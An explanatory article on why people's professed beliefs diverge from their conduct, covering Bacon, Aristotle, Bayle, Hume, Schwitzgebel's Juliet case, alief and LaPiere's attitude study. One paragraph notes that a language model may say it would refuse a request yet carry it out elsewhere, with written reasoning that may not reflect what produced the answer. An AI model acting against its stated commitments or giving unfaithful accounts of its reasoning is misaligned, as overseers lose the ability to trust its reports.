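# Stated beliefs and actual conduct: why what an agent professes can differ from what drives its actions

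## What is the gap between professed belief and conduct, and who described it first?

People often sincerely state an opinion or intention and then act against it. A professed belief, which philosophers also call an avowal, is what an agent sincerely says it thinks, values or would do. Conduct is what the agent does when the occasion arises. The say-do gap is any mismatch between the two, whatever its cause. The English philosopher and statesman Francis Bacon (1561–1626) gave a famous explanation of it in "Of Custom and Education", a short essay published in 1612 and enlarged in 1625. Aristotle had already worked on the problem in the fourth century BC, in reply to an older argument by Socrates. Pierre Bayle and David Hume later returned to it and disagreed with Bacon and with each other about the cause.

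### Bacon's three claims

In *The essays or Counsels civil and moral of Francis Bacon*, Bacon traces thoughts, speech and deeds to different sources. People's thoughts follow their "inclination", or natural bent. Their speech follows their "learning and infused opinions", which they absorb from teachers, books and company. Their deeds follow custom, meaning what they have grown used to doing. On this view, a man who talks well and acts badly need not be a hypocrite, because his speech and deeds have different sources and won't necessarily agree.

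Bacon gives little argument for this. Almasi, in *Monster-like Angel and Angelic Monster*, a study of the idea of custom in Bacon's writings, points out that the "therefore" after the opening sentence introduces no real conclusion, because Bacon only repeats his division, now with Niccolò Machiavelli as an authority. He borrows Machiavelli's rule that anyone planning a desperate conspiracy should choose an assassin who has already killed, rather than rely on a man's natural fierceness or bold promises.

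Machiavelli concludes in *Discourses of Niccolo Machiavelli* that nobody can vouch for a man's courage without having seen it tested. His chapter on conspiracies (Book III, chapter 6) collects cases of resolute men who failed at the last moment. A slave sent to kill the captive Roman general Marius lost his nerve at the sight of him. The men who had plotted against Sitalces, king of Thrace, went to the appointed place, did nothing, and blamed one another afterwards. Antonio da Volterra cried out "Ah traitor!" on reaching Lorenzo de' Medici, which saved Lorenzo's life.

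Bacon leaves out Machiavelli's remark that even a man of firm spirit, used to the sword and to killing, will be confused at such a moment, so practice lowers the risk of failure without removing it. More importantly, Machiavelli advises the recruiter that a past deed is better evidence than a promise, whereas Bacon claims that repetition makes the man able to act. Machiavelli's advice could be sound even if Bacon's causal claim is false. The man who killed once may always have been that sort of man, and his record would then be evidence of his nature rather than of custom.

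Bacon admits four exceptions, all men Machiavelli could not have known about because he died in 1527. The friar Jacques Clément killed Henry III of France in 1589, and François Ravaillac killed Henry IV in 1610. Jean de Jauréguy shot and wounded William of Orange in 1582, and Balthasar Gérard killed him two years later. Bacon calls such killers "men of the first blood", meaning beginners, and says they were as steady as butchers. He attributes their steadiness to superstition, which had made a religious vow as strong as custom. He treats this as a minor exception to his rule, but it is a large one, because these men did what they had sworn to do and were moved by doctrine, a clear case of "infused opinion". The rule therefore needs qualifying. What people profess seldom determines what they do, but it can when their conviction is strong enough.

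The 1625 version adds Indian sages who burn themselves, Spartan boys who bore a whipping without flinching, Russian monks who sit all night in freezing water, and an Irish rebel who petitioned to hang by a twisted branch because earlier rebels had been hanged that way. These examples show how much people will endure for custom, but not that custom defeats belief, since the monks presumably believe in their penance. Bacon describes the gap between words and conduct directly in a general remark, without an example. Men "profess, protest, engage, give great words", he writes, and then carry on as before, like "engines moved only by the wheels of custom".

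Bacon argues that, since custom rules conduct, people should take care to acquire good customs while young, when the tongue and the joints are still supple. Education is "in effect, but an early custom". Teaching therefore has two roles in the essay. As instruction it supplies opinions and therefore talk, while as training it supplies conduct. Bacon adds that custom works most strongly in company, where example, rivalry and the wish for glory reinforce it, and he complains that in his day the most effective means of forming people were used for the worst ends. He also doubted how much custom and education could achieve. Almasi compares the editions and finds that in 1612 Bacon called education "nothing else but" early custom and wrote that states "doe not mende the seeds" of virtue; by 1625 he had softened the second remark to "do not much mend".

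On Almasi's reading, custom has already settled what people will do by the time they act. Their reason matters earlier, when they arrange the conditions under which good customs will form. This reading fits the essay better than it fits Bacon's thought as a whole. In *The Advancement of Learning* (1605), he had mocked the idea that a blind custom of obedience binds people more surely than a duty they understand. He compared it to saying that a blind man with a guide walks more safely than a man who can see.

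### Aristotle on people who only have the words

The older debate began with Socrates, who denied that the problem exists. Aristotle, in *Characters Other Than Virtue and Vice*, the seventh book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, reports that Socrates thought it absurd for knowledge to be present in a man and for something else to drag it about like a slave. On this view, anyone who acts against what is best must be ignorant of what is best. Aristotle replies that this plainly conflicts with experience. The Greek word for acting against what one judges best at the time of acting is *akrasia*, which is "incontinence" in older translations and "weakness of will" in modern English.

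Aristotle's own explanation, in the next chapter of *Characters Other Than Virtue and Vice*, relies on different senses of "know". A person can have knowledge without using it. Acting on knowledge also takes two premises, a general one ("dry food is good for people") and a particular one ("this food is dry"), and someone may firmly hold the general premise without using the particular one. People who are asleep, mad or drunk have knowledge in a still weaker sense, and he thinks that anger and sexual desire put people in much the same state, since these passions visibly alter the body.

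He applies this to sweet food. Someone accepts a general rule against tasting it, but also thinks that sweet things are pleasant and sees that this thing is sweet. If appetite is present, the person connects what they see with the thought about pleasure and reaches for the food. They still hold the rule but have not applied it to the food in front of them. The profligate has bad principles but no gap between belief and conduct, because he holds that one should always pursue the pleasure of the moment and does so.

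Aristotle argues that stating a rule does not prove that a person knows it, which answers the objection that weak-willed people can often state the rule at the very moment they break it. Drunkards can recite the verses of Empedocles, an earlier philosopher, beginners string together the phrases of a subject they do not yet understand, and actors speak lines. Another translation, *States of Character Other Than Virtue and Vice*, says that for a person to know something, "it must become part of oneself, and that takes time".

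Aristotle's account of recited words is the nearest ancient forerunner of Bacon's claim about speech, but the two differ. For Aristotle, the recited words reflect knowledge that is at an early stage or suspended, and the same knowledge would govern action if fully absorbed. Bacon gives words and deeds separate sources, so more learning may improve only what a person says. They are closer on habit. Later in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that habit is hard to change because it is like nature, though easier to change than nature itself, and that people become virtuous by doing virtuous things. Bacon complained that Aristotle gave too little practical advice on how to do this.

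Aristotle says that Socrates contradicts experience, but he ends up conceding much of Socrates' view. He concludes that passion overcomes only a perception of the particular case, never knowledge in the full sense. Awkwardly, this leaves almost no room in his theory for a person who sees clearly what is best, keeps it in mind and does something else. Philosophers still disagree about whether someone who recites a rule and breaks it really believes it.

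### Bayle and Hume on what moves people

Pierre Bayle (1647–1706), a French Protestant who taught and wrote in exile in Rotterdam, described the gap in *Various Thoughts on the Occasion of a Comet* (1682), which attacks the belief that comets are warnings from God. He argued that comets carry no clear message, so each nation would interpret them through its own religion, and a God who sent them would be spreading idolatry. Opponents could reply that idolatry is at least better than atheism, so Bayle had to show that atheists need not behave worse than believers. He did this with a general thesis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Bayle* (2003) summarizes as the claim that people do not act on the basis of their principles. He held that their real motives are custom, education and passion.

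Bayle draws his evidence from history. He names atheists with a reputation for virtue, from Diagoras in antiquity to Lucilio Vanini, whom the authorities burned in 1619. He also writes in the *Pensées sur la Comète* that Christian doctrine ought to have cured Christians of superstition about omens but has not, because "l'homme est toujours homme" (man is always man). The Calvinists attacked everything they considered Catholic superstition but kept believing in omens.

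After a fellow Protestant complained, the church authorities in Rotterdam made Bayle add explanations to his *Dictionnaire historique et critique* (translated 2000). In them he defends a milder claim, that the fear and love of God are "not always the most active principles" in human action. Love of praise, fear of disgrace and temperament often count for more. He describes a soldier who has given up everything for his religion. When someone insults him over a trifle, he cannot rest until he has fought, though he believes that killing or dying in such a quarrel leads to damnation.

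The soldier's case supports the milder thesis and counts against the blunt one. He had already lost everything he owned for his faith, so it clearly could move him, but when he was insulted, shame moved him more. The list of virtuous atheists is weaker evidence because it depends on whom historians chose to remember. Bayle partly concedes this when he allows that there may have been debauched unbelievers whose names nobody recorded.

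In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (Book 2, part 3, section 3, published in 1739), David Hume (1711–1776) asked the more basic question of whether a belief can move anyone at all, and answered that reason alone never can. Reasoning discovers facts and connections, for instance that a certain medicine cures a fever, but nobody takes the medicine because of that discovery unless they also want to be well. The desire provides the impulse to act, and reason only directs it. Hume added that if reason cannot produce an impulse, it cannot resist one either, since only a contrary impulse could do that. He concluded that reason is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions.

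Hume thought reason and passion seem to fight because some passions, such as kindness to children or a general wish for one's own good, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. When principle seems to lose to desire, he argued, a calm passion has lost to a violent one. By strength of mind he meant that the calm passions prevail. In 1737 Hume told a friend to read Bayle's dictionary as an aid to understanding Hume's own writings, but the articles he picked out were on metaphysics, so the letter does not show that he got his view of motives from Bayle.

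Faced with a man who praises sobriety but drinks, Bacon would point to his years of drinking and prescribe a different routine, begun early and preferably in company. Aristotle would say that desire keeps the man from using what he knows, or that he only ever learned the words. Bayle would ask whose contempt the man fears if he refuses a glass. Hume would say that the man does have a calm desire to be sober, but wants the drink more. The deepest disagreement is between Aristotle, who thinks that a judgement leads to action once it is fully grasped and applied to the case at hand, unless something prevents it, and Hume, who thinks that no judgement does so without an accompanying desire. Observation can check Bacon's and Bayle's claims, which are about what usually happens, but it can hardly test Hume's, because one can always attribute a calm desire to a person who acts on principle.

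### Five causes of the same mismatch

None of the four men distinguishes all the causes of a mismatch between words and actions. Suppose Anna tells her colleagues on Monday that people ought to cycle to work and that she will cycle tomorrow, but on Tuesday she drives. There are at least five possible explanations for what she did.

| Cause | What happened | What would give it away |
|---|---|---|
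| Lying | Anna never meant to cycle. She wanted her colleagues to think well of her. | She says something else to people whose opinion does not matter to her. |
| Weakness of will | At the door she still judges that she ought to cycle. It is raining, and she takes the car. | She knows as she does it that she is going against her own judgement. |
| Habit taking over | She picks up the car keys as she does every morning and is halfway to work before she remembers the bicycle. | With the keys in another room, she would have cycled. |
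| Ignorance of oneself | She sincerely thinks that she wants to cycle. She likes the idea of it and has never wanted to do it. | She drives on dry days too, and has a new reason each time. |
| Changed circumstances | Her son falls ill in the night and she drives him to the doctor. | Had she known on Monday, she would have said that she would drive. |

If Anna was lying, her statement was not sincere, so strictly it was not a professed belief and there is no say-do gap, but a colleague who hears the promise and then sees the car cannot tell. Changed circumstances involve no failing, because any ordinary promise carries unstated conditions. Machiavelli gives an example in Giovanbattista da Montesecco, who was in the plot to kill the Medici at a dinner but refused when his fellow conspirators moved the killing to a church.

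Anna's driving may also have more than one cause. She may drive out of habit on most days and out of weakness when it rains, and mistake one for the other. If she says that the rain made her drive, but she would have driven anyway, she is confabulating, which means giving a false explanation of her own behaviour while believing it. Hume's calm passions, which people take for reason, would regularly cause such mistakes. Bayle, by contrast, thought that anyone who looked inward would see that their own motives were mixed.

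A disposition is a standing tendency to act, feel or think in a certain way in certain circumstances. A habit is narrower. It is a link between a cue and a response, learned by repetition, that prompts the response without a fresh decision. Bacon's "custom" covers both habits in this sense and the shared practices of a group. A self-report is an agent's answer to a question about its own attitudes, reasons or behaviour. Psychologists who compare self-reports with conduct across many people usually give the result as a correlation (r), a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two variables rise and fall together.

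Researchers now ask the same question about AI systems. A language model is an AI system that developers train to predict text and then train further to act as an assistant. This later training, called post-training, shapes how the model answers and acts. Many models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A chain of thought is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer. A model may state in one conversation that it would refuse a certain request and then carry out that request in another, and its written reasoning may or may not explain the difference.

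## Does someone who acts against a professed belief really hold it?

Aristotle held that weak-willed people who recite a rule while breaking it do not know it in the full sense. Modern philosophers similarly ask what a person believes if they sincerely say one thing but regularly act as though the opposite were true.

In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes an imaginary white American philosophy professor named Juliet. She has studied the research on race and intelligence, is convinced that the races are equally intelligent, and argues for this sincerely and forcefully. Yet on the first day of each term, the black students never look bright to her. A good comment from a black student surprises her more than one from a white or Asian student, although her black students make good comments just as often. This bias affects how she grades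 and leads discussions. When she helps hire an office manager, she needs more evidence to be convinced that an applicant is intelligent if the applicant is black, and she expects less wit from a cashier who is black.

Juliet may know that she is biased. She sometimes tries to compensate by interpreting black students' remarks generously, but she cannot watch herself all day, and her generosity can turn into condescension. She is not lying, and she need not be deceiving herself. Her case is not simply weakness of will either, because the bias affects her judgments of particular people as well as her actions. Schwitzgebel invented her, so the example does not show how common such people are. It does fix what she says and does, so philosophers can test their theories of belief against the same facts.

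### If sincere judgment settles the matter

Many philosophers would say that Juliet believes what she professes. Saul Kripke proposed in 1979 that if a normal English speaker sincerely assents to a sentence on reflection, they believe what it states. L. Jonathan Cohen wrote in 1992 that believing something means tending to feel it is true when one considers it, whether or not one is willing to act on it. Schwitzgebel calls this kind of view "intellectualism" in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (2017).

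According to intellectualism, Juliet is right when she says "I believe that the races are equally intelligent", so she keeps her authority over her own mind. Aaron Zimmerman defends the same verdict by looking at how people treat one another's beliefs. Suppose someone absent-mindedly carries rubbish to where the bin used to be. Nobody would call that person ignorant or argue with them about where the bin is, as they might if the person had a false belief. Giving Juliet arguments for equality is equally pointless, because she already accepts them. Zimmerman concludes that conduct of this kind comes from something other than belief, such as habit.

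Saying that Juliet holds the belief she professes can mislead people, because they also talk about beliefs in order to know what to expect. "She believes that the races are equally intelligent" would mislead a black student who asks a friend whether to take Juliet's course. Schwitzgebel adds that people would have mixed reactions to Juliet. Her colleagues could praise her grasp of the research but hardly her deep egalitarian convictions, and they could fairly criticise her for assuming that an applicant is not clever.

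To justify counting only what people say and consciously judge, intellectualists often argue that beliefs respond to evidence, whereas habits and reflexes do not. In *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Marley-Payne replies that both respond imperfectly. He imagines a teenager who changes his mind about the job market when his friends tell him it has become harder, but not when his family does. A baseball fielder who sees the ball in flight cannot say where it will land but runs to the right place, so his movements respond to evidence that his words do not. Conscious reasoning can even make predictions less accurate. In one experiment that Marley-Payne cites, basketball experts who had to analyse their reasons before predicting a game's result did less well than experts who simply predicted it.

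Another proposed mark of belief is that it combines freely with a person's other beliefs in reasoning. Marley-Payne points out that people who can easily spell "deny" may fail to think of a four-letter English word ending in "eny", so even knowledge that people can put into words is not always available when they need it. These examples count against the claim that only verbal judgment is sophisticated enough to be belief. They do not prove that Juliet's bias is a belief, because the bias could respond to some evidence and still differ from belief in other ways.

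David Hunter holds the opposite view, that people can have beliefs they judge to be false. His view implies that Juliet believes black people are less intelligent. Schwitzgebel admits that he would lean towards this view if he had to choose, because it better describes her daily life. But this view ignores which side she takes in an argument and how she reasons when she stops to think.

Darrell Rowbottom suggests that in some such cases the belief changes with the situation, so Juliet might believe in equality during a debate and lose confidence in it in front of a class. Schwitzgebel asks what she believes while she is mowing the lawn and thinking about neither the debate nor the class. He also imagines her grading a black student's essay on racial equality, agreeing with its conclusion while undervaluing the essay, so she cannot be switching between the two views.

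### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

The English philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that a belief is a tendency to do many kinds of things, only some of which involve talking. Someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin will say so, agree with others who say so and draw conclusions from it. They will also skate warily, shudder, imagine accidents and warn other skaters.

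Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, builds on this idea by proposing that each belief has a "dispositional stereotype", the cluster of dispositions people tend to associate with it. His example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge. Some dispositions are behavioural, such as going to the fridge when one wants a beer. Others are phenomenal, meaning they concern conscious experience, such as feeling surprised to find no beer there. Others are cognitive, such as concluding that there is beer in the house. To believe something is to match its stereotype "to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects", and what is appropriate depends partly on why one is asking. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient, not even the disposition to assent.

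Someone can depart from the stereotype for a belief and still hold it. If Joe keeps quiet about his beer because he is stingy, or because speaking would set off a bomb, he still believes that it is there, because his silence has a special cause and he fits the rest of the stereotype. Juliet's deviations have no such cause, and they run through her teaching, hiring and casual conversation. She fits part of the stereotype for believing in equality but misses much of the rest, so Schwitzgebel concludes that she is "in between" believing and not believing.

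Juliet is entirely confident when she argues for equality, so Schwitzgebel does not mean that she is unsure. He compares her to a computer that runs well except just after a print job. If asked whether it is stable, a careful owner would explain when it crashes, though a plain "yes" might be enough for someone who wants to play games on it, and a plain "no" for someone who needs to print a dissertation. Similarly, "she believes it" is good enough if the question is which side Juliet will take in a debate. Schwitzgebel thinks that once someone has described all her dispositions, there is nothing more to find out about whether she believes it.

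This answer is awkward in ordinary conversation. If a colleague asked Juliet for her opinion and she said "I partly believe in equality", the colleague would think she had doubts about the research. Critics also object that the theory describes her conduct without explaining it, because if her belief is the pattern in her conduct, it cannot also produce that pattern.

Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, object that most beliefs have no typical pattern of effects. A person who believes that it is half past six may go back to sleep or jump out of bed, depending on whether there is a train to catch. Socrates believed that his cup contained hemlock, and he still drank it. The belief that Napoleon died on St Helena leads most people to do nothing, except perhaps answer a quiz question. On their view, a belief is stored information, and what people do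 with it depends on their desires, their other beliefs and their situation. They argue that defining a belief by its usual effects is like defining the distance between two places by how long the journey takes on various forms of transport.

Schwitzgebel anticipated part of this objection. His stereotypes include conditions such as "if one wants a beer", and he never tried to define belief without mentioning other mental states. The objection is still a good one for beliefs with few practical consequences, but it is weaker in Juliet's case, because a belief in equal intelligence has reasonably definite consequences for a teacher who wants to grade fairly.

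### Alief and the glass walkway

Gendler (2007), in *Alief and Belief*, starts with the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the canyon's rim, with a drop of thousands of feet below. People who walk out on it must believe it will hold them, or they would stay off. Some nevertheless tremble and cling to the side. Gendler says they believe they are safe but "alieve" that they are in danger.

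An alief is a mental state made up of a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act, linked by association. On the Skywalk, these are the sight of a cliff edge, fear and an urge to retreat. Something in the person's surroundings or mind triggers all three together. A belief leads to action only when combined with a desire, whereas an alief activates the response directly.

Gendler rejects several more familiar explanations. The visitors are not deceiving themselves, since they readily say that the walkway is safe. Nor are they gambling on a good outcome. Forgetting does not explain such cases either. Gendler once left her wallet at home before a trip and borrowed cash from a friend. She told him the cash was useful because she did not have her wallet, and rummaged in her bag for the wallet to put the cash in. The psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues gave people a piece of fudge,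 then offered them more of it in two shapes. People were very reluctant to eat a piece shaped like dog faeces, although they knew that the ingredients were the same.

Schwitzgebel applies Gendler's distinction to Juliet. On that account, she would have racist aliefs but believe that the races are equally intelligent. That would explain why she can win the argument for equality and still be biased, since Gendler thinks that aliefs change through habit rather than in response to evidence.

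Juliet's bias is harder to explain as an alief because it is much broader than a fear of heights. Schwitzgebel agrees with Gendler that a man trembling on a glass floor believes it is solid. The man's fear is a narrow exception, and he does not conclude that the glass will break. Juliet, however, judges that one applicant is less able than another, or that an essay deserves a lower grade. If aliefs include such judgments, they are no longer simple automatic responses, but if they don't, they can't explain the part of her conduct that harms other people. Albahari (2014) accepts that alief is a real kind of mental state but thinks it explains less than Gendler claims.

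### Beliefs as stored representations

Many philosophers of mind think that to believe something is to have a mental representation of it that plays the right part in reasoning and action. They often use the metaphor of a "belief box" in which the mind keeps the representations it treats as true. Schwitzgebel objects that this metaphor encourages a yes-or-no answer to whether Juliet believes in racial equality.

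Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, whom Moore and Botterill follow on this point, reply that the mind can store a representation without being able to retrieve it every time. Someone may be unable to recall that an old university friend was called Konstantin, yet pick the name from a list. Moore and Botterill also argue that Schwitzgebel's in-between cases are of different kinds. In the Konstantin case, the person has trouble retrieving the name. They think that Antonio, another of Schwitzgebel's characters, has conflicting beliefs, since he feels sure in church that there is a higher power but does not defend religion in debates. In other cases, a conscious belief conflicts with information that only unconscious processes can use. They object that Schwitzgebel's theory treats these differences only as differences in how well people fit a stereotype.

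Representationalists disagree about people like Juliet. Mandelbaum thinks they hold two contradictory beliefs, which the mind can store separately and use on different occasions. Moore and Botterill think Juliet has one belief, in equality, and an unconscious state that produces her other reactions. However, they discuss a milder case, also Schwitzgebel's, in which Juliet says that all races are equally beautiful but responds more favourably to images of conventional white beauty. Unconscious processes could well produce that response. The Juliet who grades essays and chooses staff is conscious of what she is deciding, so their explanation does not obviously apply to her.

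A drawback of representationalism is that Juliet's words and conduct may not be enough to settle what she believes without knowing how her mind stores and retrieves information. Schwitzgebel also doubts that it helps to say she believes both things. A listener would want to know in which respects she acts as an egalitarian and in which she does not, and once they know that, the word "both" only adds confusion. A representationalist can answer that it adds a claim about causes, namely that two separate states inside her produce the two kinds of conduct.

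Moore and Botterill concede that there may be no clear answer to what a person "really" believes, even when the facts about the person's mental representations are clear. That brings them close to Schwitzgebel's verdict on Juliet. They still disagree with him about whether something beneath the pattern explains it and should be called belief.

### An avowal as a commitment

On the theories so far, "I believe that the races are equally intelligent" describes Juliet's mind, accurately or inaccurately. Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), treats such an avowal as a commitment to a position rather than a report of something she has discovered about herself. When someone asks Juliet what she believes about race and intelligence, she considers the research and makes up her mind, instead of reviewing her past grading and hiring decisions.

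Schwitzgebel notes that Moran, Robert Brandom, Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit all emphasise that people who avow a belief take on the task of regulating their future thoughts and actions. Schwitzgebel adds that avowals can cause anxiety, because people have to live up to them to make them true.

On this view, Juliet's grading shows that she has failed to keep to a position she took, not that she described herself wrongly. Her colleagues are entitled to hold her to that position. This explains why the bias is a failure by her own standards. It also explains why "the evidence suggests that I believe in equality" would be such a strange answer from her, since she would be talking about her own opinion as if it were someone else's.

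But we can infer more from Juliet's commitment about what she ought to do than about what she will do. People can sincerely make promises they seldom keep, and the student choosing a course still needs to know how Juliet grades. The idea of commitment also doesn't settle whether she believes in equality while she is failing to live up to it. An intellectualist could say the commitment is the belief, and Schwitzgebel could say it is one part of a larger pattern. Moran's point about avowals is compatible with either answer.

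### Schwitzgebel's practical argument

In his 2017 paper, Schwitzgebel sets aside his earlier theoretical arguments and asks which use of the word "belief" would be best for us. He thinks the facts sometimes leave a classification open. An ordinary adult is a person and a coffee mug is not, but people have to decide whether to apply the word "person" to a fetus or a hypothetical conscious robot. His main example is Daniel, a graduate student who insists that low-paid workers deserve as much respect as professionals and then talks down to a man clearing tables. Schwitzgebel thinks the facts also leave open whether Daniel believes what he says, and he thinks the same about Juliet.

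He argues that because belief is central to philosophical theories of mind, action and knowledge, the word should refer to the most important thing it plausibly can. In his view, how people generally act, feel and think matters more than what they endorse when they reflect, so "belief" should refer to that general pattern, and "judgment" can refer to the endorsement.

He gives three reasons for this. First, saying without qualification that Juliet believes in equality implies that she has what matters most, though changing one's life is harder than talking. Second, philosophers should study the whole of thought and action, and their central terms should reflect that. Third, and above all, he thinks intellectualism lets people feel too comfortable about themselves. Under his definition, Juliet would have to look at how she treats her students to find out whether she believes in equality, not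 just ask herself whether it is true.

He accepts that the change has a drawback. People attribute beliefs both to convey what someone would say and to predict or explain what that person will do. Speech and conduct usually agree, since someone who believes that class starts at two will say so and turn up at two. In Juliet's case they conflict, so any definition of belief will suit one use better than the other. He also admits that people like Daniel might become defensive when told that they do not fully believe what they say. Research on confronting people about prejudice has not yet established whether a gentler approach works better.

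A critic can reply that Schwitzgebel removes the gap between belief and conduct by definition. If acting accordingly is part of believing, nobody can fully believe one thing while regularly doing another, and we can conclude that people act on their beliefs without observing how they behave. The Chinese philosopher Wang Yangming (1472–1529) took a similar position on moral knowledge. He held that nobody knows what is right and has trouble doing it, so people who neglect their parents do not really know that neglect is wrong. Schwitzgebel does not go quite so far, because he thinks sincere judgments count partly toward belief.

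Schwitzgebel discusses a practical version of the worry. Daniel might find his behaviour less jarring if he could say that it fits what he partly believes. Schwitzgebel doubts that many people would take this as a reason not to change. He adds that people sometimes act more wisely than they speak. A mother who insists that her underachieving son will soon be a top salesman, but acts more cautiously, may do well to stay cautious.

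The charge of stipulation is only partly right. Schwitzgebel's definition turns the mismatch between belief and conduct into one between judgment and belief, which he calls a "gulf" in the subtitle of his 2010 paper, but it doesn't change what Juliet says or how she grades. Intellectualists stipulate something too, since if sincere assent is enough for belief, no amount of biased grading could show that Juliet does not believe in equality. Schwitzgebel's definition would cause trouble, however, for psychologists who study how well beliefs predict behaviour, because they must measure the two separately and cannot do so if "belief" already includes behaviour. They can avoid the problem by measuring professed belief.

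### Which disputes are about words?

Much of the dispute between Schwitzgebel and the intellectualists is about how to use the word "believe", and he says himself that it is partly terminological. Two philosophers might agree about everything that Juliet would say, feel and do, and about the mental processes that produce it, and disagree only about whether to say that she believes in equality or that she partly believes it. The choice of word may still affect, for instance, how hard people try to change.

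Whether to call Juliet a racist is a separate question. *Am I A Racist?*, an article on implicit bias, compares accounts that define racism by a person's beliefs, behaviour or feelings. The answer depends directly on a theory of belief only if racism is defined by belief.

Other disagreements are empirical. Gendler expects automatic responses to change through habit, while Schwitzgebel thinks they often respond to evidence, sometimes at once. For example, when he starts parking in a new lot, he may immediately begin to turn the right way on leaving his office, without thinking about it. Marley-Payne cites a 2008 study in which white students who shared a dormitory room with a black student became less biased in their automatic responses over time. That result does not settle the disagreement, because living with someone provides both new evidence and a lot of repetition. A better test would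 be to give people one convincing new fact and check whether their automatic responses changed immediately.

Philosophers also disagree about how many separate states lie behind Juliet's conduct. Keith Frankish, in a published comment on Marley-Payne's paper, credits her with two beliefs. One is reflective and guides her when she consciously recalls it, as when she campaigns for fairer grading rules. The other is non-reflective and operates by default, as when she casually remarks that a student isn't very bright. He expects argument to change the reflective belief more easily, and his account implies that Juliet should stop and think before she acts. Marley-Payne thinks there are more than two clusters and that what a person believes can differ from one task to another. On Frankish's view, one would expect Juliet's unguarded reactions in class, in interviews and in shops to change more or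 less together, whereas on Marley-Payne's view she might become fair in interviews and stay biased in class.

Representationalists claim they can better explain experiments on how people think. People told to make a pile of spades and clubs are faster and make fewer mistakes than people told to make a pile of cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, although the two piles are the same. Representationalists say this is because the second group's mental representation of the instruction contains negations, which take longer to process. A list of dispositions can include the difference in speed but doesn't explain it. Schwitzgebel could accept the explanation and still deny that the representation is the belief, but then the dispute would be about words again.

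The claim that avowals are commitments also suggests a prediction. If avowing a belief leads people to regulate themselves, as Schwitzgebel says, Juliet should grade somewhat more fairly after defending equality in front of her colleagues than she would if she held the same opinion but nobody had asked her about it.

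## How well do attitudes and intentions predict what people do?

Psychologists study the say-do gap by asking many people what they think or intend and recording what they do. In this research, an attitude is a person's overall judgement of something as good or bad, for example that avoiding red meat is good. An intention is a decision to act, such as "I intend to exercise five times a week". Both count as professed beliefs here because researchers learn about them from what people say. The field's best-known early study seemed to show that such statements predict almost nothing about what people do.

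### LaPiere's travels with a Chinese couple

Richard LaPiere, a Stanford sociologist, doubted that a questionnaire could show how people would behave. In the 1920s he had asked people in France and England whether they would accept non-white people in their homes and hotels. The answers matched hotel policies, which excluded non-white guests more often in England. However, *Attitudes and Behaviour*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Frankfurt, points out that a hotel's policy is also only a statement.

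Between 1930 and 1932, LaPiere travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple. Prejudice against Chinese people was widespread, and he expected many refusals. The three of them visited 67 hotels, auto-camps and tourist homes and 184 restaurants and cafés. Only one of these 251 establishments turned them away, an auto-camp that LaPiere thought "rather inferior". He judged that 72 of the restaurants and cafés treated them better than ordinary customers.

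Six months after the visits, LaPiere wrote to the establishments and asked whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. About half replied. Of these 128, 118 (92%) said no, nine were unsure and one said yes. He also collected answers from 128 places that the couple had not visited, and 113 of those said no, so the visits had probably not put the owners off. The missing replies cannot explain the contrast either, because the 118 that said no were nearly half of all the visited establishments he wrote to.

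The study has serious flaws. A waiter or desk clerk served the couple, but the owner or manager probably answered the letter, so the two may have disagreed. The couple were well dressed, spoke English without an accent and smiled a lot, while the letter described nobody in particular and may have made owners think of a stereotype. LaPiere was usually there, and having a white companion may have helped, although the couple were also served 31 times without him. Turning people away in person also means an awkward scene and a lost sale, and a refusal by letter avoids both. Because he sent the letters after the visits, the answers could not strictly predict how the couple were treated.

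LaPiere's results also cannot show whether the owners who were less hostile on paper were more welcoming in person, because almost all of them said no and almost all of them served the couple. A correlation can only be calculated when people differ on both measures. It is also unaffected by a gap that is the same for everyone. If everybody exercised for exactly one hour a week less than they had promised, the correlation between promised and actual exercise would still be a perfect 1. LaPiere found a very large gap between what people generally said and what they generally did, but most later studies report correlations, which do not measure that gap.

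*The Relationship Between Attitudes and Behaviors*, a chapter in a textbook on persuasion, says LaPiere concluded that attitudes did not influence behaviour. Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that this common reading is wrong. LaPiere defined an attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way, so on his view the owners' attitudes showed in how they treated the couple. He found a discrepancy between those attitudes and the answers to a questionnaire, which he considered mere verbal reactions to an imagined situation. He warned against assuming that such answers show what people will do. Sechrest (2010), in *Not all attitudes are created equal*, agrees that for LaPiere attitudes were behaviour, and calls it nonsense to worry about whether the two are related.

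This is close to Schwitzgebel's proposal about belief, and it has the same drawback for measuring how well attitudes predict conduct. Psychologists now usually define an attitude as an evaluation, which leaves open whether people act on it. LaPiere's warning applies under either definition. *Talk Is Cheap*, an article on research methods in sociology, argues that many survey and interview researchers commit the "attitudinal fallacy" of inferring conduct from what people say.

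Most of LaPiere's establishments behaved better than they said they would. Schwitzgebel's Juliet, by contrast, professes equality but grades unfairly. *Attitudes and Behaviour* cites research since the 1980s in which many white people say they are not prejudiced, although white people still discriminate against other racial groups, for example against people with Arab or Black names in the rental market.

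### Matching the question to the act

In 1969 the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed studies comparing attitudes with behaviour and found an average correlation of only about .15. He concluded that attitudes were much more likely to be unrelated or weakly related to behaviour than closely related to it. If he was right, attitude surveys were of little use for predicting what people would do.

Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein replied in 1977 that researchers had often compared mismatched measures of attitude and behaviour. Any act involves an action directed at a target, in a particular context and at a particular time. A question about an attitude may specify all four or almost none. They argued that an attitude should predict behaviour well only if researchers measure both at the same level of specificity. This is the principle of compatibility, also known as the principle of correspondence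 or specificity. LaPiere's letter does not satisfy it, because the letter asked about Chinese people in general, while the staff had to decide about two pleasant, prosperous-looking people in front of them.

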